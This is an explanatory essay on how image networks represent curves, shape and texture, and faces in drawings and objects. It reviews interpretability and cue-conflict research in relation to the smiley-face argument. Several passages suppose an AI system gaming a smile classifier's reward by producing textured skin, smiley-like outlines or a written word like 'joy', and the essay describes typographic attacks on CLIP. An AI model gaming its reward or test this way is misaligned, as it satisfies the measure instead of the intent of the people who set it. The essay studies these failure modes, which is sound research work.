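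The similar behaviour of the replacement circuit is unusually strong evidence that the researchers understood the geometry of the original. If they had misread the original weights, the new ones they wrote would be unlikely to produce it. But Shah notes that the replacement did not handle changes in colour and texture as the original does, so the simplified circuit lacks whatever makes the original detector respond to a curve regardless of what it is made of. The smiley argument depends on that property, because an ink line and a lip have only their shape in common. On this point, the argument therefore has to rely on the tests with photographs and drawings.

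### A mouth, a drawing and a molecule

None of these tests compared a smiley's mouth with a photographed one, so we can only infer, though fairly safely, that both can excite the same neuron. The neurons respond to plain drawings and to curved boundaries in photographs of many kinds of objects. Each neuron in mixed3b depends on a limited patch of the picture, which may contain the arc of a mouth but no eyes, chin or hair. Within that patch, the two mouths can be very similar curves.

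The inference extends to molecules because an image is a grid of numbers with no scale attached. If each pixel of a portrait covers a millimetre of the person's face, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels has a radius of six centimetres. In a microscope image where each pixel covers a tenth of a nanometre, an arc that looks the same has a radius of six nanometres, ten million times smaller. If the two images have the same pixel values, they produce the same activations throughout the network.

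In practice the pixels would differ. Visible light is too coarse to show a shape a few nanometres across, so the machine would need something like an electron microscope, and the image would probably be grey and grainy. The arcs would probably also give somewhat different activations. Curve detectors respond slightly more strongly when the colours on the two sides of a curve differ, as where a lip meets skin, while the line of a drawn mouth usually has the same background above and below. The size of the arc in pixels matters too, so a small smiley in the corner of a picture might activate mixed3b less than a large one. One neuron can still respond strongly to both arcs, but it doesn't follow that its activation is equal for both, still less that the whole layer has the same activations.

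### What later layers do with a curve

The next layers use the outputs of curve detectors to detect more complex shapes. Olah and colleagues traced connections from curve detectors to detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Two pictures can therefore activate the same curve detector in one layer but differ in the next, where only one of them activates a circle detector.

Suppose a simplified circle detector adds the outputs of eight curve detectors, one for each eighth of a ring, and then subtracts 5. Each curve detector outputs 1 if its arc is present and 0 if not. A smiley's round outline contains all eight arcs, so the circle detector outputs 8 − 5 = 3. In a photograph, the hair and neck might interrupt the outline of the face and leave only four arcs, so the total is −1 and the output is 0. The circle detector therefore distinguishes the two pictures even if the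 mouth detector has the same activation for both. A readout can use this difference to reject the smiley if it gives circles a negative weight, but not if it ignores them.

Neurons in later layers can also respond to curves as parts of more specific shapes. In mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, Cammarata's team found a neuron that looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, which could belong to a mouth, but it also responded to curves at two other angles. The ImageNet photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans from an angle, and the team concluded that it was better described as a detector for tilted circles.

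Dog-head detectors are a more elaborate case. Olah asks how anyone could know that one of them isn't just detecting snouts, or fur found only on heads. Feature visualisation for that neuron produced a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement. Olah and colleagues also found that the network handles left-facing and right-facing dogs along two separate pathways, each suppressing the other, before later neurons respond to either. The neurons for a head with a neck require the head to be on the correct side. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the network could have relied on eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

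These intermediate features affect the network's final classification. When the team removed a detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. This supports the idea that a class score depends on particular combinations of features, although Olah's slides give no error rates.

A drawing and a face might still share many features. The newsletter Dynamically Typed lists circle detectors, eye detectors and crude detectors for very small heads, as well as curve detectors, in its summary of the OpenAI team's work on InceptionV1's first five layers. A smiley has a circle, two spots where eyes would be and roughly the layout of a head, so it could activate several of these neurons. Some later networks also have neurons for facial emotions, as Shah notes about CLIP.

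InceptionV1 can't show how a smile classifier would treat a smiley, because ImageNet has no category for smiles. An engineer would have to train a new readout, and the result would depend on the training examples. In the first dataset in Yudkowsky's essay, the negative examples include a boat and a car. A classifier that relied only on a smile-shaped arc might do badly even on this dataset, because a boat's hull can form such an arc and the bottom of a car's wheel certainly does. Training on the boat and the car therefore pushes the readout towards combining the arc with other features.

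As in the three-feature example, more than one combination of features could fit the labels. A rule that requires an arc below two dark spots would include the smiley, but one that requires an arc surrounded by skin would exclude it, so the shared curve detector is not enough to show that the classifier puts mouths and smileys in the same category. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including a much larger share of the early layers than of the network as a whole. The features that distinguish the two rules are more likely to be in the later layers, where the team understood less.

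### Features spread across several neurons

Studying neurons one at a time also misses features that no single neuron represents. A layer of *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. A network can use these extra directions to store more features than it has neurons, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. When it does, some neurons respond to several different features, such as the one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

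Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations at one position in the picture, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of that feature present. Training penalises a large sum of the fᵢ(x), so most features are zero for any given input. For mixed3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many features as neurons in the part of the layer under study, and trained on activations from ImageNet photographs.

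Some of the resulting features closely matched the curve detectors that Cammarata's team had described. Others responded to orientations that no neuron in the family covered, which Gorton confirmed with the same kind of artificial curves. The earlier team had suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to arcs in two very different orientations, helped fill these gaps. Gorton's autoencoder split one of these neurons mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover double one. As the penalty increased, the leftover feature shrank and the two ordinary ones grew, which suggests that the leftover feature was partly a product of the method.

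Another of Gorton's examples is more relevant to telling a drawing from a face. One neuron in mixed3b responds to boundaries, and responds more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a detector for boundaries of any kind and a detector for boundaries with fur, both at the same orientation. So a layer can represent both the shape of an edge and something about the material beside it, even when a single neuron mixes the two. If it does something similar for skin, the information needed to tell a lip from an ink line is already available in the layer where their arcs look alike. Nobody has shown this for lips, and Gorton presents the results as early examples without systematically defending how typical they are.

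Curve detectors are less self-contained than they first appeared. InceptionV1 divides mixed3b into parallel branches with weight grids of different sizes, and the known curve neurons are concentrated in the five-by-five branch. In a further experiment across all the branches, Gorton found that curve features were among the most concentrated in that branch, but no feature of any kind had more than about 80% of its positive weight there. A full comparison of how the network represents two arcs would therefore have to cover more than the ten neurons. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work with a related method and reported examples of superposition across layers. It concluded that understanding the whole network would take more work, including automated ways to interpret its features.

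Curve detectors also appear in vision transformers, a newer kind of network that cuts a picture into patches. Human annotators found them among the roughly 6,600 features they examined. As in convolutional networks, features progress from simple properties such as colour in the early layers towards parts of objects in the later ones.

Some people in AI safety find such results encouraging. If very different networks all learn edges and curves, which people also recognise, perhaps the world determines which concepts are useful, and capable machines will end up with human ones. This would count against the inductive bias that Yudkowsky feared. But the evidence is much better for curves than for categories such as "person" or "happy". Edges and curves help with almost any task involving pictures, while only some tasks require telling a smiling person from a picture of one.

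The forum post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* uses trees to illustrate a further difficulty. A network trained to predict people will learn how they decide whether something is a tree, because that predicts their behaviour. But a good enough fake can fool people, so a machine that maximised their judgement could fill the world with fakes. In a comment below the post, the author compares this to filling the universe with pictures of smiling humans. Much of the author's remaining optimism rests on the possibility that some concepts are universal, but they expect the concepts of more capable systems to drift further from human ones. Curve detectors are some evidence for universality at the level of simple shapes, where a drawn mouth and a real one may look the same to a person too.

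## Whether networks classify by texture or by shape

A network can represent both an object's shape and its surface texture, and researchers have argued since 2018 about which determines how it classifies the object. The answer matters for smiley faces because a drawing has the outlines of a face but lacks the texture of skin.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Many researchers assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared this idea with the possibility that networks rely mostly on texture, a pattern with the same statistics throughout a region, such as fur or skin. They first showed people and networks silhouettes and edge drawings of objects, and people did far better. But the networks might have failed only because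 they had never seen such pictures in training, so the team needed more natural-looking images in which the shape and the texture belonged to different categories.

They made these cue-conflict images with style transfer, a method that uses a trained network to combine two pictures. For a photograph of a cat, the program records how active each feature is at each position. For a close-up of elephant skin, it records only how strongly each pair of features occurs together:

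Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

Here Fᵢ(p) is the activation of feature i at position p. The sum runs over all positions, so it preserves which features occur together but not where they occur. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its features lie roughly where the cat's do and its sums are close to the elephant's. The result is a cat's outline covered in grey, wrinkled skin.

ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, rated the skin alone as 81.4% Indian elephant and the original cat as 71.1% tabby cat. It rated the combined picture as 63.9% Indian elephant, 26.4% indri (a lemur) and 9.6% black swan, leaving about 0.1% for all other classes, including every kind of cat.

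The full test combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures from the same 16 categories, such as cat, knife and truck. Four networks had classified all the source pictures correctly. People saw each of the 1,280 combinations for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Shape bias is the share of answers that named the shape's class, out of those that named either class:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

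| Participant | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

InceptionV1, whose curve detectors are well studied, assigned the texture's class in more than two thirds of these cases, so good curve detectors evidently do not make a network classify by shape.

Geirhos and colleagues then gave every ImageNet photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture could learn to classify by texture or by shape. Classifying ordinary photographs had apparently required little information about shape. Networks limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the right class in their top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of stylised images.

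Stylised training also made ResNet-50 more robust to most kinds of distortion, though not to blur. A version trained on both stylised and original images, then fine-tuned on the originals, reached 76.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard version. Many researchers concluded from this that a more human-like shape bias would make networks better in general.

### Where the preference comes from

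Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether the architecture or the data was responsible for texture bias. Some of their pictures showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter (shape) or the small ones (texture). Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data to do so. The architecture therefore did not prevent the networks from using shape.

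They found that the way engineers prepare photographs was a larger cause. To get more variety from a dataset, engineers usually train on random crops, some of which cover as little as 8% of the picture. A crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but no outline. The team used larger crops, distorted colours, blurred the pictures and added noise. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, where "sketch accuracy" means accuracy on hand-drawn pictures of the ImageNet classes.

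| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| The same with larger crops | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Stronger changes and longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

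In the first row, the shape bias of 19.5% is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), which excludes the roughly 40% of answers that named neither class. The share of correct shape answers more than tripled by the last row, so the network did make more use of shape. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, and accuracy on sketches stopped improving well before shape bias did.

Changing the architecture or the training objective had smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues also extracted more shape information from the later layers than the network's answers reflected, so part of the preference for texture came from how the network used its features rather than from a failure to measure shape.

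A more general explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured it through spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as hair. When they strengthened the simplicity bias of CLIP networks, sensitivity to high frequencies usually fell more than sensitivity to low ones. On its own, this would suggest that networks rely on broad outlines rather than fur, the opposite of what the cue-conflict test found. Simplicity bias therefore can't explain a preference for texture unless texture is also the simplest way to separate the classes.

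*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) supports this more qualified explanation. Networks trained on artificial images first learned whichever class had the most distinctive frequencies, even when those were the highest ones. Zebras, whose stripes produce unusually strong middle and high frequencies, were among the first classes learned by networks trained on ten ImageNet classes.

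Wang and colleagues removed frequencies one at a time and measured how much the network's error increased. They then filtered every test image to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for a class. With the zebra's frequencies, an 18-layer network still recognised 80% of zebras, but it also labelled 12% of the other images "zebra", up from 0.2% before filtering. They call this a frequency shortcut, a small set of frequencies that is enough to produce a certain answer whatever the image shows.

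In the team's most striking example, the network classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence. It misclassified a horse, which is shaped much like a zebra, as an ox, and its zebra score rose when the team blended the patterned cloth into the picture of the horse. These are only two pictures, but they fit the measurements well.

Stylised training removed the zebra shortcut but created another based on shape. When images were filtered to keep only the frequencies most important for recognising Siamese cats, the stylised network recognised 98% of Siamese cats but also gave that label to 55% of images of other classes. Evidently, a network can use shape as crudely as texture. This one relied on a cat-like outline that contains too little information to distinguish a cat from most other things.

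### Larger networks and networks trained with language

Shape bias rose considerably as networks grew. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes ViT-22B, a network that Google researchers trained on about four billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. One version had a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for any machine-learning model at the time. Most vision networks had a shape bias of 20–30%.

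The most shape-biased network, the version that scored 87%, was not the most human-like in every respect. It took images 384 pixels wide, and a version for images 560 pixels wide made errors more like people's. Size alone does not prevent shortcuts. When Wang and colleagues tested a smaller vision transformer on images that retained only the frequencies they had identified for the stylised network, it mislabelled 22% of the images without Siamese cats as "Siamese cat".

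Vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model so users can ask about pictures, fall between the older networks and people in shape bias. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave such models the cue-conflict images with a list of possible classes. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. Many used the same CLIP image network, which scored about 60% by itself, and most of the models scored higher. Asking for a short caption instead of a choice from the list changed the average shape bias only slightly.

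The wording of the prompt could change whether a model answered by shape or by texture. For one model, different instructions moved shape bias between 49% and 72% without much effect on accuracy. Instructions that favoured texture often worked better than those that favoured shape. Gavrikov and colleagues concluded that the image network passes on both kinds of cue and that the language model tends to suppress one. The models they tested, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, have long been superseded, so the scores are a poor guide to current products, though the effect of wording may well persist.

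More recent experiments also suggest that language changes which cues a network uses. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image networks trained with language guidance relied more on shape and less on texture in small cue-conflict images. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a different conflict, between a written word's meaning and the colour of its ink. The models mostly answered according to the word, and CLIP's representation separated words more clearly than colours. If shape and texture work similarly, networks may rely on whichever cue has values further apart in the representation, but the experiment did not test this.

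### The dispute over whether the bias exists

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the conclusion that Geirhos's team drew in 2018. They point out that the texture pictures also carry colour and pieces of outline, and that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture's class takes up more of the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have led them towards shape. When two cues conflict, a network can also follow the more conspicuous one even if it could classify well without it.

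They instead removed one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut a picture into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces while mostly preserving edges. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from a list of class names. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| Participant | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed |
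|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 with modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, the form of an object's parts. In images 224 pixels wide, each of the 36 squares is about 37 pixels across, so shuffling them breaks up most parts but leaves fur and skin intact. A network that depended mainly on texture should have performed well on the shuffled images, but the standard ResNet-50 did not. Modern training greatly improved the results with the same type of network, which is also evidence against a fixed bias.

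The comparison between the columns is less convincing because the two treatments were not equally thorough. By the team's measurements, smoothing left about half the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of a network's accuracy after smoothing may therefore have come from the remaining texture. The team acknowledges that it could not remove either cue completely and that the edges of the shuffled squares may themselves cause errors.

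Ali Kayyam (2026) takes the opposite view in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Kayyam argues that convolutional networks remain "fundamentally texture-biased" and that more data will not change this. Their neurons combine information from small areas first, and pooling, which summarises neighbouring activations, discards the exact positions on which global shape depends.

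Kayyam trained several small networks on 28-by-28-pixel images in which every square contained stripes and every circle contained dots, so either cue was enough to get all the training labels right. Only the object was textured, which avoided the problem of textured backgrounds. When he swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so his versions of both kinds of test agreed.

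Kayyam's results are good evidence that networks can ignore a perfectly reliable shape, but weaker evidence that convolution is the reason. The comparison included a vision transformer and a simple network without convolution, and texture alone consistently gave better results than shape alone. The pictures used only one pair of shapes and one pair of textures, so the stripes and dots may simply have been easier to extract. Kayyam also tried a network that limited how many neurons could be active at once. It relied more on shape in these pictures, but the improvement did not carry over to textured digits or clothes.

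He replies to successes like Hermann's that data changes a network's behaviour but not its underlying mechanism, so the bias returns when the data changes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They overlaid small photographs with textures and varied the probability that the texture matched the object's class. Networks first trained with a 10% match, which is chance level for ten classes, later chose the texture's class in only 7% of cases where texture and object indicated different classes. After one further pass through training data in which texture was a reliable cue, they chose the texture's class in 83% of these cases, and after 48 passes they chose it in 100%.

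So the texture bias can return quickly, as Kayyam expects, but it did so because texture helped predict the labels in the new data. In another of the team's experiments, which used simple shapes, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer both learned to rely on texture when it reliably predicted the label. Park and colleagues also found that degrading the images did not help if texture still predicted the label. The usefulness of texture in the data explains their results better than convolution alone does.

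Networks can fail to make good use of texture even when it is the right cue. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested networks on texture-based tasks such as recognising fabrics, types of ground and diseased tissue. The networks relied mostly on a few low frequencies, which carry background effects such as shading, although the finer detail was more informative. Removing those low frequencies from both training and test images improved accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary tests and up to 40% on images with added fog. A network with a strong built-in preference for texture should have used the finer detail without this filtering.

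In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the measurements on both sides. In some cue-conflict images, one cue is practically invisible, such as a keyboard under elephant skin. People agreed fairly well on the shapes in these images but poorly on the textures, so the famous 96% may partly reflect how hard the textures were to recognise. The shape-bias ratio is also misleading, because a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

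Kim and colleagues collected new pictures that people and networks recognise more easily, and scored each cue separately against all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Convolutional networks recognised the shape in 46% of cases and the texture in 63%. These figures show considerable ability with both cues, but they don't measure a preference, because the classes used for shape, such as clocks, differed from those used for texture, such as strawberries.

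The dispute is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues allowed a texture to contain small shapes, so many bottles side by side count as a bottle texture, while Burgert's team would count the form of a single bottle as shape. Geirhos and colleagues also asked which cue wins when both are present, whereas Burgert's team asked which cue a network cannot do without. The cue-conflict results are still valid answers to the first question for the networks of 2018, but later evidence is against treating them as a permanent property of convolutional networks.

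### A drawing without skin

None of this research used smileys, so applying it to them is inference. Suppose a classifier has learned the category "smiling person" from photographs of people, boats and cars. If it relies mostly on texture, it should reject a drawn smiley, because the drawing has no skin or hair. If it relies on shape, it may accept the smiley, which still has a round outline, two spots and an arc. Giving the classifier a more human-like shape bias could therefore make it more likely to mistake a smiley for a smiling person.

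People have the strongest shape bias, yet they rarely mistake a smiley for a person. Both can be true because the cue-conflict score measures which kind of object people choose, without revealing whether they also know that they are looking at a picture of one. In the test, people could only click on one of 16 icons, each of which stood for a kind of object. Someone who clicks on the cat icon for a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin does not believe that it is an ordinary cat.

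The closest evidence comes from drawings of other things. In Hermann's experiments, ResNet-50 became better at recognising sketches as its shape bias initially increased, meaning it more often put a drawing in the same class as the photographed object. This is the desired behaviour on a sketch benchmark, but it would be the error Yudkowsky described if a designer wanted real smiling people.

Wang and colleagues also tested their networks on tabby cats in paintings, cartoons, sketches and similar styles, and counted "Siamese cat" as the right answer. Stylised training raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 49%. But when the pictures were filtered to keep only the frequencies most important for the Siamese cat class, the stylised network labelled 93% of the cats and 74% of the other pictures "Siamese cat". It may therefore have done better on the drawn cats because it matched them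 to only a very rough cat shape.

A texture bias would keep the classifier from labeling a smiley as a human smile only if texture helped it during training. If every training picture shows a face, the readout may ignore skin, as it did in the three-feature example, even if the network relies on texture to classify ordinary objects. If Burgert's team is right about local shape, even a standard convolutional network depends on the kind of feature that a drawn mouth and a real one share.

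"Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters" describes a readout trained on ViT-22B's features to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities. This is almost exactly the classifier needed to test the smiley argument. The paper uses it to compare results for men and women, so it remains unknown how this strongly shape-biased network would classify a drawn smile.

The score is an unsafe target whether a classifier favors texture or shape. ResNet-50 gave the close-up of elephant skin a higher elephant score than it gave the cat-shaped picture, so a system rewarded for that score could do very well without producing an elephant. Similarly, a system rewarded by a classifier for smiling people might produce skin with no face if the classifier favored texture, or outlines much like a drawn smiley if it favored shape.

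## Whether networks see faces in drawings, symbols and objects

People see faces in clouds, electrical sockets and burnt toast, which psychologists call face pareidolia. They don't make the mistake Yudkowsky feared, because they can see the likeness to a face and still know that no person is there. Someone who sees a grin on the front of a car knows that it is a car, and someone who reads a smiley as a happy face doesn't take it for a human being. Experiments with face-like objects, drawings and emoji can show whether networks also group these things with faces while distinguishing them from people, which makes these experiments the closest tests of the smiley example so far.

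### Face detectors and face-like objects

Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, collected about 5,000 pictures from the web of objects in which people see faces, and removed any that contained a real human or animal face. Annotators marked and described each face. They considered 31% of the faces happy and judged that slightly more than half were there by design. A quarter looked human to them, and the rest looked like animals (21%), cartoons (21%), robots, aliens or something else.

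The team then tested a small and a larger version of RetinaFace, a leading face detector trained on photographs of crowds, sports events and other scenes with people. They gave each version several kinds of extra training. The table gives average precision on the face-like objects, which rises when a detector finds more of the marked faces and falls when it detects faces elsewhere.

| Extra training | Small version | Larger version |
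|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| More human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Faces in objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal faces and faces in objects | 36.4% | 31.7% |

RetinaFace, a detector trained on people, detected no face in most of the objects. This counts against the idea that any network trained on human faces will classify anything with two spots above an arc as a face. However, RetinaFace had far better training data than the learner in Yudkowsky's essay. It was trained on more than 100,000 labelled faces, and everything else in those photographs served as a negative example.

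Training on animal faces made the detector accept many more objects, although nobody had labelled any object as a face. Hamilton and colleagues write that this closed about half the gap between training on human faces and training on the objects themselves. That is right for the larger version of the detector, but for the small one it was less than a third. The researchers suggest that people may see faces in things partly because our ancestors had to notice animals as well as each other. The experiment can't establish that, but it shows that widening a category in one direction may also widen it in another. A filter that reduces reliance on texture helped only slightly, so the lack of skin was probably not the main reason the detector rejected the objects.

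Hamilton and colleagues also asked why people don't see faces everywhere. In one of their models, a face has four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Each region must contain exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three kinds. If a random picture contains on average λ features of each kind per region, the chance that one region fits is λe^(−4λ), and the chance that all four fit is

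P = λ⁴ e^(−16λ)

The chance that random features form a face is highest at λ = 1/4, or an average of one feature of any kind per region, where it is about 1 in 14,000. At λ = 1 it falls to about 1 in 9 million, because stray features usually spoil the face. The chance is also low when λ is very small, because parts of the face are usually missing.

Researchers showed people random noise with different amounts of fine detail and asked how many faces they saw, from zero to nine. People saw the most at an intermediate level, a filter width of 16 on their scale. Detectors with the extra training also found the most faces in noise of medium complexity. A drawn smiley has the right features in the right places and almost nothing else. This arrangement is rare in random patterns, but its rarity doesn't protect detectors from a person or machine that makes one on purpose.

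### Training on faces, objects or both

*Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) compared networks with recordings of human brain activity. The recordings came from an earlier experiment in which 22 people looked at pictures of 32 real faces, 32 face-like objects and 32 similar objects without faces. The brain's response to the face-like objects most resembled its response to real faces about 165 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Its resemblance to the response to ordinary objects was stronger overall and peaked later, at 255 milliseconds. The brain apparently registers the likeness to a face quickly but soon distinguishes the object from real faces.

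Gupta and Dobs trained the same type of convolutional network on five combinations of tasks. None was trained on face-like objects. In the table, "match with brain" is the highest correlation between how similarly the network treated each pair of pictures and how similarly the brain did. The last two columns give the average share of the eye or mouth region that supported the answer "face" for a face-like object.

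| Training task | Match with brain | Eyes | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify people and categorise objects | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Categorise objects | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Categorise objects and detect faces | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Identify people | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Identify people and detect objects | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The networks that had learned to categorise objects matched the brain better. Learning to identify people as well did not improve the match, although Gupta and Dobs had expected it to. But only the network trained on both tasks relied heavily on the "eyes" of the objects, as people do. Most of the others relied much more on the mouth than on the eyes, which is a slight concern for smile recognition. The correlations are all small, and the study used only 32 face-like objects.

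The networks trained only to identify people, not to recognize different kinds of objects, hardly grouped the face-like objects with faces. This fits Hamilton's finding that a detector trained on human faces mostly fails to detect faces in such objects. Broader training seems to produce more human-like pareidolia, so a network that groups a socket with faces may have learned a more human-like category than one that doesn't.

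In the network trained on both tasks, the later layers represented face-like objects as more similar to real faces than ordinary objects were, but still more similar to ordinary objects than to faces. A readout from these layers could therefore use either the likeness to faces or the difference from them, depending on how it was trained.

### Neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and words

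Some networks group drawings with photographs much more readily than RetinaFace grouped objects with faces. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. One of its neurons responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, to comic-book drawings of the character and to the written word "spider". Neuroscientists had found similar neurons in people, including one that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

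Goh and colleagues describe a neuron in the older InceptionV1 network that responds to human faces but not significantly to drawings of faces. A smile classifier that depended on this neuron would probably fail to recognize a smiley as a smile, even though the network's curve detectors can respond to the smiley's mouth. CLIP's training encourages it to respond to drawn faces too, because people use the word "smile" in captions for both drawings and photographs.

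Dozens of CLIP's neurons respond to emotions. One, which Goh and colleagues call a happiness neuron, responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". The surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and to shocked faces, even when most of the face is hidden. Together, these neurons respond to expressions in people and animals, body language, drawings and text. The researchers describe no separate test with smileys, but the happiness neuron very likely responds to them too. They also warn that these neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion, which may not match what anyone in the picture feels.

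In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) found that each neuron they studied significantly affected CLIP's output for fewer than 2% of images. The happiness neuron could therefore have a large effect for pictures of smiles and almost none for other images.

*Exploring mental representation of visual emoji symbols through human similarity judgments* describes an experiment in which people picked the odd one out from sets of emojis, using 48 emojis that included faces, animals, objects and signs. CLIP's similarity scores matched people's judgements better than the scores from a language model or a network trained only to reconstruct images. But the correlation was only 0.38, so CLIP still grouped emojis quite differently from people.

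The most detailed study of a smiley tested language models, which read drawings as text. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, a preliminary report from the AI company Anthropic, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) gave the company's Claude models faces made of keyboard characters and faces written in SVG, a code that describes a picture as circles, lines and curves. They removed any code comments that would reveal what was drawn. Using sparse autoencoders, the method Gorton applied to InceptionV1, they found a feature that responded to the eyes in both kinds of drawing and to descriptions of eyes in several languages.

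A small circle in the code activated this feature only after a larger circle had outlined a face. When the team moved the lines of code for a dog's mouth away from those for its eyes, a feature for mouths responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. Tarng and colleagues compare this to pareidolia.

Another feature was active where the word "smile" was likely to come next, and it also responded to the keyboard face. Suppressing this feature while a model copied a simple yellow smiley made the model draw a frown, and suppressing it at half strength produced a straight mouth. This is good evidence that the feature helps control the drawing. The model uses the same feature for smiles in words and in drawings, as people use one concept for both. The experiment does not test whether the model would mistake the smiley for a person.

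### Objects with the wrong label

Because CLIP connects pictures with words, it can also misclassify an object that has a word written on it. Goh and colleagues wrote labels on ordinary objects, such as an apple, and found that the labels often changed the network's classification. When they digitally pasted the word "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, the score for "pizza" rose to 83.7%, and the score for "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%.

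They then measured how often this worked on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Text on the picture | Resulting class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only about 7 or 8% of the pixels. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, attributes the piggy-bank error to a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. It suggests that such neurons may be a weakness as well as a strength because they generalise "across the literal and the iconic".

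A neuron that represents finance can reasonably respond to both piggy banks and dollar signs. The error arises because the readout treats the neuron's activity as evidence that the picture contains a piggy bank. The test also restricted CLIP to ImageNet's classes, so "a dog with writing on it" was not an option. A dog label was still available, and a person asked to name the animal would have said "dog".

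A happiness neuron that responds to the word "joy" creates the same difficulty for a smile classifier, especially if the training pictures contain such words. A system rewarded for activating this neuron might only need a sheet of paper with the right word on it, rather than a person or a drawing of one.

### Asking models what kind of face they see

In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) cropped the pictures Hamilton's team had collected to their face-like regions. They asked six vision-language models to classify each region as human, animal, cartoon or emoji, alien or monster, or other. Annotators had labelled 3,408 of these regions as something other than human.

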